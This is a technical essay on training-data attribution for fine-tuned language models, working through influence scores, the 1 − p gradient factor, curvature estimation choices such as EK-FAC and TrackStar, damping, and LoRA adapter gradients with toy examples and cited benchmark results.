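*Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) proposes a way to choose fine-tuning data for a particular purpose. A gradient step on example x lowers the loss on example z by about as much as a step on z lowers the loss on x, because both changes are approximately the learning rate times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. The method therefore trains briefly on a small set of target examples and selects the candidates whose losses change most, which avoids computing a gradient for every candidate. Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on instructions chosen this way had a lower test loss than with random selection in all five setups tested, and a lower test loss than with LESS, a gradient-based method, in four.

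In their theoretical analysis, Jain and colleagues reason that the weights "will not change significantly" during fine-tuning, so one can reasonably treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear model on gradient features learnt in pretraining. They offer this as a plausible approximation and don't measure how accurate it is. Their experiments also provide little support for it, because the method recomputes the losses after every epoch (a full pass through the data) instead of relying on the base model's features.

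The symmetry of the dot product requires both steps to start from the same parameters. A pretraining document and a fine-tuning example affect the model at different stages of training, so a dot product at one checkpoint can't represent both.

Their linear model shows that influence scores can change even when the features stay fixed. An example's influence is proportional to its remaining error multiplied by how well its features match those of the target examples, in directions that the other training data have not already determined. As the model fits the example, its error shrinks, and its influence shrinks with it.

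More recent work gives other conditions for the linear view. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values, and argues that this keeps the kernel constant. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that the kernel's relative pattern stays about the same when all parameters are fine-tuned for a limited time. This would be enough to divide the credit for one query, because the shares would stay the same even if, for example, every similarity to the query tripled.

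### How far gradient features move

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) provides the most direct measurement for a recent language model. The paper computes the neural tangent kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, on 256 samples before and after each of two kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, while RLVR, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards the model for answers a program can check.

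The kernel changed little under reinforcement learning. Under supervised fine-tuning, the changes varied much more and were often far from zero. The paper also measured how far the model's internal representations had rotated, and found consistently small angles after reinforcement learning. It concludes that a linearised model can approximate reinforcement learning, which makes the choice of checkpoint less important for the direction of gradients. Supervised fine-tuning, which most attribution studies consider, appears to need more caution.

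This does not necessarily contradict the assumption in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. If every entry of a kernel grew by the same factor, the measured change could be large even though the pattern stayed the same. The length of training also matters, because the assumption covers only limited fine-tuning runs.

A large change in the kernel could favour either corpus. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability* (2025) provides some evidence about the direction of the change. It tracks kernel-target alignment, which is high when examples with the same label have similar gradient features and examples with different labels don't. The alignment rose as the language model BERT-small learned a sentence classification task. Larger learning rates shifted the alignment further towards the kernel's leading directions.

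This matches the two-layer example's prediction that features come to reflect the task the model has just learned. But none of these papers compares, before and after fine-tuning, a query's similarity to pretraining documents with its similarity to fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning makes gradients favour the fine-tuning data in the toy model, and it is reasonable to expect the same in language models, but how much this affects credit is unknown.

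The small distance that Bao and colleagues measured between base and fine-tuned weights does not imply that the gradients are similar. Gradients depend on products of many layers, so a small relative change in each layer can add up to a larger change in the gradients.

### Well-learned tokens have small gradients

The comparisons in the two-layer example so far use gradients of the model's output. The influence formula uses the gradient of the loss on the training example, which also depends on the model's error. With a squared-error loss, this gradient is the output gradient times the error.

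In the version where both layers train until the output for the fine-tuning input reaches its target of 2, the error on that input is zero, so its loss gradient and influence score are also zero. Its score is zero even though it caused the whole change in the query's output during fine-tuning, and its gradient features are more similar to the query's than the pretraining input's are. The base model met the pretraining input's target of 1 exactly, but fine-tuning raised u, which raised the output for this input to 1.6 and left an error of 0.6. Leaving out curvature, the pretraining input's score is −0.6 × 4.8 = −2.9, which is negative because more training on it would bring the query's output back down.

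Language models show the same effect through the cross-entropy loss. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, set out the mathematics. Suppose the model gives the correct next token probability p. The standard loss is L = −log p. They compare it with the negative log-odds, L_nlo = −log[p/(1 − p)], and show that the two gradients differ only by a factor:

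∇L = (1 − p) ∇L_nlo

This follows from the derivatives with respect to the logits, the raw numbers that the model assigns to each token in its vocabulary and then converts into probabilities. The derivative of L is −(1 − p) for the correct token's logit and p_i for the logit of any other token i. For L_nlo, the derivatives are −1 and p_i/(1 − p), so each derivative of L is 1 − p times the corresponding derivative of L_nlo. Both losses depend on the parameters only through the logits, so the parameter gradients differ by the same factor.

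For example, suppose there are three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004, and the first is correct. The gradient of L with respect to the logits is (−0.01, 0.006, 0.004), while the gradient of the negative log-odds L_nlo is (−1, 0.6, 0.4). The two gradients have the same direction, but the gradient of L is 100 times shorter. The length of the log-odds gradient with respect to the logits stays between 1 and √2, however confident the model is.

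A token predicted with probability 0.99 has a loss gradient 50 times smaller than one predicted with probability 0.5, if their log-odds gradients are the same length. At probability 0.999, it is 500 times smaller.

This reduces the credit given to the fine-tuning data, just as the fine-tuning example in the one-parameter model scored too low once the model had nearly fitted it.

The factor 1 − p instead grows for pretraining text that the model has partly forgotten. If fine-tuning lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.9, its factor becomes ten times larger. The increase is much smaller for tokens that were already hard to predict. If a token's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, its factor becomes only 1.125 times as large, because 1 − p can't exceed 1. Forgetting should therefore increase gradients most on text that the base model knew well, such as common facts and memorised passages.

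Yu and colleagues measured how much their models forgot during fine-tuning. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, was 5.89 for the base model on a small sample of general English. After fine-tuning it was usually two to seven times as high. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, fell from 49.5 percent to between 19.7 and 33.9 percent in the three models they tested. These large declines came from deliberately intense fine-tuning. The paper doesn't measure the gradients of pretraining text, but they are expected to be larger because the loss is higher.

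The query's gradient has its own factor of 1 − p if the output function is a log-probability. For any one query, this factor multiplies every training example's score by the same amount, so the shares don't change. But when scores are added across queries, the queries that the model answers confidently add very little to the total.

### A test with invented facts

To see how much this matters in practice, Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on made-up facts, so any correct answer had to come from the documents that teach the fact. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.

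In the main task, each fact gives a new function token a constant value, so a document might explain that the function returns that value for every integer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and test suites. The questions use a sentence pattern and inputs that never appear in these documents, so the model has to apply the fact instead of completing a memorised string.

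The researchers varied the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50, usually with 50 facts. For each question, they ranked all the fine-tuning documents by score and measured recall, the fraction of the N documents about the right fact that ranked in the top N. A random ranking would have a recall of about 0.02.

The table gives recall for several methods. TRAK compresses each gradient by random projection and uses the compressed gradients to estimate the curvature. The last two rows give results for a modified scoring rule.

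| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gradient dot product, modified | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| EK-FAC, modified | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

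TRAK's recall falls sharply as N rises, while EK-FAC's falls less steeply. Part of TRAK's drop comes from compression, since the version with more dimensions still has a recall of 0.51 at N = 50. BM25, a standard search method that matches words, has perfect recall at every N because each function has a unique name.

The researchers kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so as N rose from 1 to 50, the number of times the model read each document fell from 200 to four. The models at large N fitted their documents less closely, which should have made the 1 − p factor less harmful, yet recall still fell. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to what they call dilution. A document's usual score averages over all its tokens, but only a few of them contain the evidence for a fact, and the rest add noise.

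Their modified rule replaces the document's cross-entropy gradient with the negative log-odds gradient, which removes the 1 − p factor from each token. It then scores the document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. Averaged over all their settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

On the main task, nearly all of the improvement came from changing the loss from cross-entropy to negative log-odds. Averaged over N, this change raised the recall of the gradient dot product from 0.07 to 0.99 before any selection of tokens. Under cross-entropy, the answer token appeared among a document's ten highest-scoring positions about as often as chance would predict, or less. With negative log-odds, it appeared there 5 to 11 times as often.

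Gains were smaller on a second task, where the model learned rules for sending items to one of two queues based on their properties. The modified rule raised average recall from 0.19 to 0.55 for EK-FAC and from 0.04 to 0.31 for the gradient dot product.

A harder version of the main task added distractors, short sentences of about 12 tokens that copy the form of the question but concern a different function. This version is the most relevant to comparing two datasets because the model had fitted the distractors and the real documents to very different degrees. The average of 1 − p was about 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors and 0.007 to 0.009 for the real documents. Multiplying scores by this average gave the distractors roughly 20 to 30 times as much weight as the real documents, and recall fell to 0.02 or below for every method tested.

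Like the distractors, a typical pretraining passage contains many tokens that the model can't predict confidently, while a fine-tuned model may have nearly memorised its fine-tuning examples. The same weighting should then favour pretraining documents, possibly by a similar amount. CATT does not test this, since all its candidate documents come from the fine-tuning set.

Document length also affects the comparison, because averaging a document's loss over its tokens divides each token's contribution by the document's length. Even with negative log-odds, the gradient dot product had a recall of only 0.05 on the version with distractors when it averaged over all tokens, but 0.85 when it summed over them. Fine-tuning examples and pretraining passages often differ in length, so their scores should use the same weighting as the training loss.

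Finding the documents that teach a fact doesn't measure how much they influence the model. To test influence, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREx, an existing dataset that links facts to the sentences that state them. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest and retrained from the pretrained model with eight random seeds. They then compared accuracy on the 50 facts with that of models retrained on all the data.

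Removing the training data that TRAK selected lowered accuracy by 8 points with cross-entropy weighting and by 40 with negative log-odds. The same change in weighting increased the drop from 30 to 44 points for EK-FAC and from 7 to 22 for the gradient dot product. Choosing the top ten tokens made little further difference. Removing every sentence that the dataset lists as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so the model could evidently answer without them.

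This is good evidence that removing the 1 − p factor improves rankings within the fine-tuning data. However, accuracy on other facts of the same kind also fell by 8 to 15 points, so part of the effect was less specific. Yu and colleagues suggest that some of the removed examples taught a general pattern of answers.

The experiment doesn't show that negative log-odds scores have the right size. The model was trained on cross-entropy, so its update on each token included the factor 1 − p, with p at its value during that step. Negative log-odds removes this factor. A surprising token and one that the base model already predicted well can therefore get equal scores, although the first changed the model much more. Adding up these scores would overstate the effect of data that the model already predicted well.

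### Scaling gradients to unit length

Another way to handle gradients of different sizes is to scale each one to unit length, as TrackStar does. The dot product of two gradients is then their cosine similarity, which depends only on direction.

Scaling gradients to unit length removes the effect of anything that makes a document's whole gradient longer or shorter. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a clear case where this helps. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise, and each training step uses a randomly chosen noise level, or timestep. Xie, Li and colleagues found that the size of an image's gradient depended heavily on the timestep, so some training images appeared influential for almost any output just because they happened to get a timestep with large gradients.

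To test this, they took 500 training images with scores close to zero for a given output and recomputed the scores at the timestep that gave each image its largest gradient. The images rose an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000 by size of influence. Rescaling the gradients made the results much more specific to each output. Rescaling is tempting here too, because the choice between θ_p and θ_f can also change gradient size for reasons that have little to do with an example's contribution.

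Scaling a gradient to unit length removes the 1 − p factor for a single token, but not for a document whose tokens have different values of p. Suppose a document has an answer token at p = 0.99 and a filler token at p = 0.5, with log-odds gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its cross-entropy gradient is (0.01, 0.5), which becomes (0.02, 1.00) at unit length. A query with gradient (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with this document, because the filler token still dominates the document's gradient. If we sum the log-odds gradients instead, the document's gradient is (1, 1) and the cosine similarity is 0.71.

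This fits the results from CATT. On the main task, scaling whole-document cross-entropy gradients to unit length raised the average recall of the dot product only from 0.07 to 0.08. With log-odds gradients, average recall reached 0.99 with or without scaling.

Scaling gradients to unit length does not undo changes in their direction either. In the two-layer example, the query's cosine similarity at the base model is 0.82 with the pretraining input and 0.58 with the fine-tuning input. At the fine-tuned model with v = (1, 2), the values are 0.85 and 0.94, so the ranking still reverses.

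Scaling gradients to length 1 also hides real differences between examples. Xie and colleagues point out that in most models, a large gradient often reflects a property of the example, such as being an outlier or close to the boundary between two classes. After scaling, a passage from which the model learned a new fact has a gradient of the same length as a passage of familiar boilerplate. Scaling at θ_f removes the misleadingly small size of a memorised fine-tuning example's gradient, but it can't recover how large that gradient was when the model learned from the example.

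How much the size of an example's gradient matters depends partly on the optimiser. Adam, which developers commonly use for language models, scales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry. If each step used a single example, a confidently predicted token would move the parameters about as far as a surprising one. In a batch of many examples, though, the larger gradients mostly determine the signs, so an example's gradient size still affects how much the model learns from it.

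## Curvature estimated on only one of the two datasets

Dividing by the curvature gives less weight to directions that the training data constrain strongly and more weight to those they constrain weakly. The curvature has to be measured on some choice of data, and with two stages of training the candidates are the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data.

The dataset used to estimate curvature determines which examples look unusual. A chat transcript has gradient components that are rare among web pages but common among other chat transcripts. Its score is therefore high when curvature is estimated on web pages and low when curvature is estimated on chat transcripts, even though the model, the query and the transcript's gradient are the same.

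### A two-direction example

Suppose a model has only two parameter directions. It learns ordinary written English along the first, the prose direction, and the format of a conversation along the second, the chat direction. Each gradient is then a pair of numbers in that order. The query gradient is (1, 1), a pretraining document has gradient (3, 0.1), and a fine-tuning example has gradient (0.3, 2). All three are gradients of a log-probability, so a positive score means training on the example makes the query's output more likely.

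Pretraining text constrains prose strongly and chat hardly at all, so its curvature is (10, 0.1). The fine-tuning data have curvature (0.5, 5). Before dividing, we add a damping constant of 0.1 to each entry. With the pretraining curvature, the document's score is

3/10.1 + 0.1/0.2 = 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80

and the fine-tuning example's score is

0.3/10.1 + 2/0.2 = 0.03 + 10 = 10.0

The table repeats the calculation for other choices of curvature.

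| Curvature | Pretraining document | Fine-tuning example | Fine-tuning share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dot product) | 3.1 | 2.3 | 43% |
| Pretraining text (10, 0.1) | 0.80 | 10.0 | 93% |
| Fine-tuning data (0.5, 5) | 5.0 | 0.89 | 15% |
| Equal mixture (5.25, 2.55) | 0.60 | 0.81 | 58% |

Estimating curvature on only one corpus biases the scores towards examples from the other. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which corpus was used, and we can't infer it just from knowing that all the gradients came from the fine-tuned model.

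The two-stage formula of Bao and colleagues gives a reference score for the document because it combines the pretraining curvature with the retention factor. The corresponding score for a fine-tuning example uses the fine-tuning curvature plus the penalty strength. If the penalty strength is 0.1 and the gradients are the same at θ_p and θ_f, the fine-tuning example scores 0.89. The retention factor is 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 for prose and 0.1/5.1 = 0.02 for chat, which lowers the document's score from 0.80 to 0.06.

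Compared with these values, the pretraining curvature makes the fine-tuning example's score 11 times too high, and the fine-tuning curvature makes the document's score about 85 times too high. The reference gives fine-tuning 94 percent of the credit, almost the same as the pretraining curvature does. This is luck: the pretraining curvature also makes the document's score 13 times too high, because it leaves out retention, and the two errors nearly cancel. With a penalty strength of 1, the reference share is 65 percent. (Some researchers ignore the fine-tuning curvature, which amounts to setting the retention factor to 1. A later section discusses that assumption.)

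Mixing the two curvatures isn't neutral either, because the ranking depends on the weights. In this example, the pretraining document overtakes the fine-tuning example once the fine-tuning data have about 60 percent of the weight. Weighting by the number of examples would be no better, because with 365 million pretraining passages and 1,000 fine-tuning examples, the mixture would be almost exactly the pretraining curvature.

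Scaling gradients to unit length after applying the curvature narrows the gap but does not eliminate it. With the pretraining curvature, the document scores 0.36 and the fine-tuning example 0.99. With the fine-tuning curvature, they score 0.95 and 0.68.

### How researchers fit the curvature

The full curvature matrix of a language model is too large to store. A single layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its curvature matrix has 256 trillion entries. EK-FAC instead runs the model over a sample of text and averages two small matrices for each layer, one for how the activations entering the layer vary together and one for how the gradients at its output vary together. In this example, each has 16 million entries. Their eigenvectors (the directions along which each matrix only stretches) give the directions of the layer's curvature. A second pass over the text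 measures the average squared gradient along each direction, which EK-FAC uses as the curvature in that direction.

EK-FAC assumes that layers are independent of one another and that activations are independent of output gradients. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that these assumptions hold only approximately, and that running the calculation for longer doesn't remove the resulting error. They also note that researchers typically compute the curvature at the final parameters when training hasn't converged.

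Every quantity in this procedure is an average over the sampled text. If the sample contains no chat transcripts, the averages don't include the activations that chat markers produce. Any direction that responds only to those markers then gets a curvature near zero, and the inverse of that curvature is as large as the damping allows.

The main alternative is the second-moment matrix of the gradients, also called the empirical Fisher. Each of its entries is the product of two entries of an example's gradient, averaged over the examples. Researchers usually compress the gradients first by random projection to keep the matrix small enough to work with.

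The two methods treat well-learned text differently. The output gradients in EK-FAC come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, whereas the second-moment matrix uses the tokens that actually appear in the text. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the model gives the correct one probability p. For the actual token, the squared gradient with respect to its logit is (1 − p)². For a sampled token, the average is

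p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the actual token and the sampled token both give 0.25. At p = 0.99 the actual token gives 0.0001 and the sampled token gives 0.0099, 99 times as much. So the choice between them matters most for data the model has almost memorised, which is often the fine-tuning data. A second-moment matrix fitted on memorised examples is close to zero everywhere, and in a mixture it adds very little to the pretraining part.

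Small datasets cause a separate problem. If each example contributes one gradient, a second-moment matrix built from 1,000 fine-tuning examples has rank at most 1,000, so a block of 4,096 compressed dimensions has at least 3,096 independent directions with zero curvature. A pretraining document's gradient will usually have some component along these directions, and only the damping limits how much that component adds to the document's score.

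A second-moment matrix also depends on the checkpoint where it is computed. The gradients of the pretraining documents generally don't average to zero at θ_f, and the matrix includes the square of their average, so it can grow even when the true curvature stays the same. In the earlier one-parameter example, suppose the documents' targets have a variance of 1. The mean squared gradient is then 1 at the base model, which matches the curvature, but 2 at the fine-tuned model, where the curvature is still 1. The increase is along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model, so a second-moment matrix fitted on pretraining text at θ_f should shrink scores in that direction. It is unclear how large this effect is in a language model.

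Researchers can also take the curvature from the optimiser. Adam and Adafactor keep a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, and dividing both gradients by the square root of this average gives a rough curvature correction that ignores interactions between parameters. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that supports this correction alongside EK-FAC and second-moment matrices. An earlier version of the library's *Gradient Preprocessing* page describes computing the average as a simple mean over a dataset, with 10,000 training items in its example, while a newer version describes loading the values from a training run's optimiser.

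An optimiser's running average depends mostly on recent batches. With a typical decay of 0.999 per step, a batch keeps 37 percent of its weight after 1,000 steps and 5 percent after 3,000. Someone who uses the optimiser state saved at the end of fine-tuning has therefore estimated this part of the curvature mainly from fine-tuning data, perhaps without meaning to.

### What damping does

Damping adds the same constant to the curvature in every direction. It barely affects directions where the curvature is much larger than the constant, but largely determines the result where the curvature is much smaller. In the two-direction example, a damping of 0.1 raises the pretraining curvature from 10 to 10.1 for prose and from 0.1 to 0.2 for chat.

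More damping reduces the effect of the fitting data. The table shows the fine-tuning example's share of the credit under each curvature.

| Damping | Curvature from pretraining text | Curvature from fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 15% |
| 1 | 84% | 21% |
| 10 | 57% | 36% |
| 100 | 45% | 42% |

Both columns approach 43 percent, the share that the plain dot product gives. The two analysts agree under heavy damping because it discards the curvature.

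The same damping also has a larger effect on a corpus with smaller curvature. If the fine-tuning curvature were 100 times smaller because the model had nearly memorised those examples, a damping of 0.1 would act like a damping of 10 in the table, and the fine-tuning share would be 36 percent instead of 15.

Some damping is unintentional. Instead of using EK-FAC, one can calculate the effect of the inverse curvature by starting from a rough answer and correcting it many times. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that stopping after J corrections of step size a has roughly the effect of adding 1/(aJ) to the damping, and that low-curvature directions are affected most because they converge last. In the two-direction example with pretraining curvature, stopping after 100 corrections of size 0.01 lowers the fine-tuning example's score from 10.0 to 1.8, but the document's only from 0.80 to 0.39.

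Their own method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC's estimate to speed up these corrections, so it needs hundreds of them instead of thousands. They tested it with the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well summed influence scores predict the results of retraining models on random halves of the training data. ASTRA beat plain EK-FAC in almost all settings, and in many of them its influence scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the retraining results. The largest gain was for an image model with convolutional layers, where averaging over several trained models gave a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

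An experiment on two small image datasets used only the directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, which was lowered in steps from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵. The scores predicted retraining much better when they included the low-curvature directions, and kept improving as these directions converged. The curvature of these directions also depends most on the fitting data, because a direction that is nearly flat on one corpus may curve steeply on the other. Damping them heavily would remove this dependence along with much of the useful signal. Each model had a single training set, though, so the experiment doesn't test how a curvature fitted on one dataset performs on another.

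### TrackStar's mixed curvature

Fitting the curvature on the training data alone can distort influence scores even without fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues tested models that had only been pretrained, using factual questions in fixed templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They found that the highest-scoring passages largely mimicked the template instead of bearing on the fact. All the questions for a given relation share a template, so their gradients share large components, but the template's wording may be rare in the pretraining corpus. Curvature fitted on that corpus then does little to shrink the shared components.

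TrackStar therefore mixes two second-moment matrices:

R = λR_eval + (1 − λ)R_train

R_train is computed from the gradients of the training passages and R_eval from the gradients of the questions. Any direction that most questions share has a large entry in R_eval, so dividing by R shrinks it. TrackStar applies R^(−1/2) to the query and passage gradients, then scales each to unit length.

Using R_eval alone would cause the opposite problem. Directions that rarely appear in the questions would have almost no curvature, so the inverse would enlarge them too much. With few questions, the matrix might not be invertible.

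Chang and colleagues chose λ so that R_eval dominates in roughly the 1,000 strongest of 65,536 directions and R_train dominates in the rest. This gave λ = 0.90 when they searched Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 when they searched C4. The longer C4 passages have larger gradients, so R_eval needs more weight to have the same effect. A weight of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that the questions determine 99 percent of the curvature.

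They tested the parts of the method with the 8-billion-parameter model on 5,415 facts and 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. The table gives two measures of whether the method finds sentences that state the fact. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the rank of the first such sentence, and recall is the share of facts with at least one such sentence in the top ten. The last column gives the average change in the probability of the right answer after one training step on a retrieved sentence.

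| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall in top ten | Change in answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35% |
| Unit length only | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65% |
| Unit length, optimiser correction, R_train | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar (the same with mixed R) | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |
| BM25 word matching | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |

Replacing R_train with the mixture raised the mean reciprocal rank by 24 percent but the change in answer probability by only 3 percent, so the mixture mostly helped the method find sentences that state the fact. The difference between the two measures is even clearer for BM25, which found far more of the right sentences than the method did but changed the answers less than half as much.

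The gains were similar when TrackStar searched all of C4. Including R raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.252 to 0.338 and the change in answer probability from +1.95% to +2.11%. The baseline left out the whole matrix, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

The mixture improves the search by deliberately removing credit for the template. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which features to shrink is "somewhat subjective" and that any set of examples could define them. Removing that credit is harmless for tracing a fact to its source, but it is a problem for dividing credit for a whole answer, because the answer's format may be what fine-tuning taught.

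If all the queries in the two-direction example are chats with curvature (1, 20), mixing this with the pretraining curvature at λ = 0.9 gives (1.9, 18.0). The pretraining document then scores 1.5 and the fine-tuning example 0.26, so fine-tuning's share falls from 93 percent to 15 percent. The mixing therefore removes most of the credit for the chat format before the scores are added up.

Quirke and colleagues tested how well several methods predict the effects of retraining, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Across 50 queries and 400 retrained models, the average rank correlation was 0.257 for EK-FAC, 0.184 for TrackStar, and 0.983 for MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run. TrackStar's compressed gradients could explain its lower correlation, so the result is weak evidence about the mixed curvature. The test also scored only fine-tuning data.

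### Suppressing style in Bergson

Bergson provides TrackStar's mixture as an option when the queries and the training data come from different distributions. By default, it sets the weights so that about 1,000 directions shrink. In its documentation, the mixing weight α multiplies the query matrix in *Gradient Preprocessing* but the training matrix in *Experiment Walkthroughs*, so a user who copies a value from one page to the other would reverse the mixture.

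The walkthrough also describes an experiment that comes close to testing curvature from one distribution on another. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Influence* that scores based on a single test example can favour similar syntax over similar meaning, and the experiment is a controlled case of this. Each fact in its training set appears in only one style, with 95 percent of the examples in Shakespearean English and 5 percent in pirate speech. The queries use the opposite style, so a fact learned in Shakespearean English is queried in pirate speech, and any training example that matches the query's style states a different fact.

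According to the documentation, plain cosine similarity should fail here because style dominates the gradients. Curvature fitted on the training set may not help much, because that set is 95 percent Shakespearean and constrains pirate speech only weakly. The inverse curvature would enlarge whatever the pirate examples have in common, just as the inverse of the pretraining curvature enlarged the chat direction. Pretraining data usually outweighs fine-tuning data by far more than 95 to 5.

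Bergson offers several other curvatures for comparison:

- the second-moment matrix of the queries, which shrinks what the pirate questions share
- a mixture of the query and training matrices
- a matrix built only from the difference between the average pirate gradient and the average Shakespearean gradient, which targets the style direction itself
- a version that first removes the main directions in which matched pairs of sentences differ, then applies the training curvature

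According to the walkthrough, a different change worked best by a significant margin. It rewrites each query as a plain question and answer, ignores the gradients of everything up to the question mark, and applies the curvature of the training data. The page gives no accuracy figures for this comparison.

The experiment also applies the inverse curvature only to the query gradient before scaling both gradients to unit length. *Gradient Preprocessing* advises against this for cosine similarity, because the training gradient is then divided by a length that ignores the curvature. In the two-direction example with pretraining curvature, correcting only the query gradient gives the document a score of 0.05 instead of 0.36, while the fine-tuning example gets 0.99 either way. The comparison between curvatures might therefore come out differently with the recommended method.

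## Adapters and other restrictions to part of the parameters

Gradients for every weight of a large model take a lot of compute and storage, so many researchers score examples with only part of the model. They may use only the adapter trained during fine-tuning, the last layer, or the MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Each of these choices leaves out some credit, and it can leave out far more from one corpus than from the other.

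### What an adapter's gradients contain

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a layer's pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two small matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is small, such as 4 or 8. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights, while its rank-8 adapter has 65,536.

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Small changes dB and dA change W by dB·A + B·dA, and the loss changes by the sum of the products of matching entries in G and that matrix. Collecting the terms in dB and those in dA gives

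gradient for B = GAᵀ

gradient for A = BᵀG

*LoRA-GA²* (2026) gives the same expressions with an extra factor α/r, a fixed scale that LoRA implementations apply to BA.

GAᵀ keeps only the part of G along the r input directions stored in A, and BᵀG keeps only the part along the r output directions stored in B. Any part of G outside both sets appears in neither product. With rank 8 in a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the two sets together cover about 0.4 percent of the possible directions, so nearly all of a gradient with no special relation to the adapter is lost.

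Fine-tuning usually starts with B at zero and A filled with small random numbers. BᵀG is then zero for every example, which leaves only GAᵀ, a kind of random projection like the ones TRAK uses to compress gradients. Its dot products are noisy, but averaged over many random choices of A they are proportional to those of the full gradients, so at this point the restriction favours neither corpus.

The first training step ends this neutrality. It sets B to −ηG_f Aᵀ, where η is the learning rate and G_f is the gradient of the first fine-tuning batch, so the output directions in B now come from the fine-tuning data. From then on, a document gets a large gradient for A only if its gradient aligns with those directions. Some methods have no neutral phase. *LoRA-GA²* takes several trial steps on the full weights, undoes them, and initialises the adapter from the main directions of the gradients it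 collected.

### A 2 × 2 example

Suppose a layer has a 2×2 weight matrix and a rank-1 adapter with A = (0, 1) and B = (0, 1)ᵀ, so BA adds 1 to the bottom-right weight. Suppose also that the log-probability gradients for a query, a pretraining document and a fine-tuning example are all zero off the diagonal. The query's diagonal is (2, 1), the pretraining document's is (2, 0), and the fine-tuning example's is (0, 1).

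Over the full matrix, the document scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the fine-tuning example scores 1 × 1 = 1. In the adapter, GAᵀ is the second column of G and BᵀG is the second row. Both are zero for the document, so it scores 0. Both are (0, 1) for the query and the fine-tuning example, so the fine-tuning example scores 1 + 1 = 2. Its score doubles because a training step on it changes both A and B, and each change raises the bottom-right weight.

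The document's score of 0 badly understates its effect. Pretraining moved all of W₀, including the top-left weight, where the query's gradient is largest. Small changes to this adapter can alter any of the other three weights but not that one, so a small shift that pretraining made there survives fine-tuning with a retention factor of 1. In the other three weights, fine-tuning may cancel part of the shift. Computing scores in the adapter's parameters therefore keeps the directions in which fine-tuning is most likely to have overwritten a pretraining document's effect and drops those in which the effect survives.

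A more consistent method scores each example in the parameters that it actually moved.

| Parameters used | Pretraining document | Fine-tuning example | Fine-tuning share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix for both | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Adapter for both | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Full matrix for the document, adapter for the fine-tuning example | 4 | 2 | 33% |

The last row still leaves out curvature, and it depends on the scale α/r. That scale multiplies both adapter gradients, so it multiplies their dot product by (α/r)², which is 64 when r = 4 and α = 32. A larger scale does make each adapter step move W further, but nothing similar applies to W₀, so with plain dot products a training setting partly decides the division of credit. Dividing by the adapter's curvature removes the factor (α/r)², since that factor multiplies the curvature too.

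### Ranking only the fine-tuning data

For comparing only fine-tuning examples, gradients should be computed in the adapter, because W₀ did not change during fine-tuning. Suppose two fine-tuning examples have gradients with diagonals (3, 1) and (0, 2), with the same query and adapter as before. They score 7 and 2 over the full matrix, but 2 and 4 in the adapter. The adapter's ranking is correct because the first example's large top-left gradient could not change the model.

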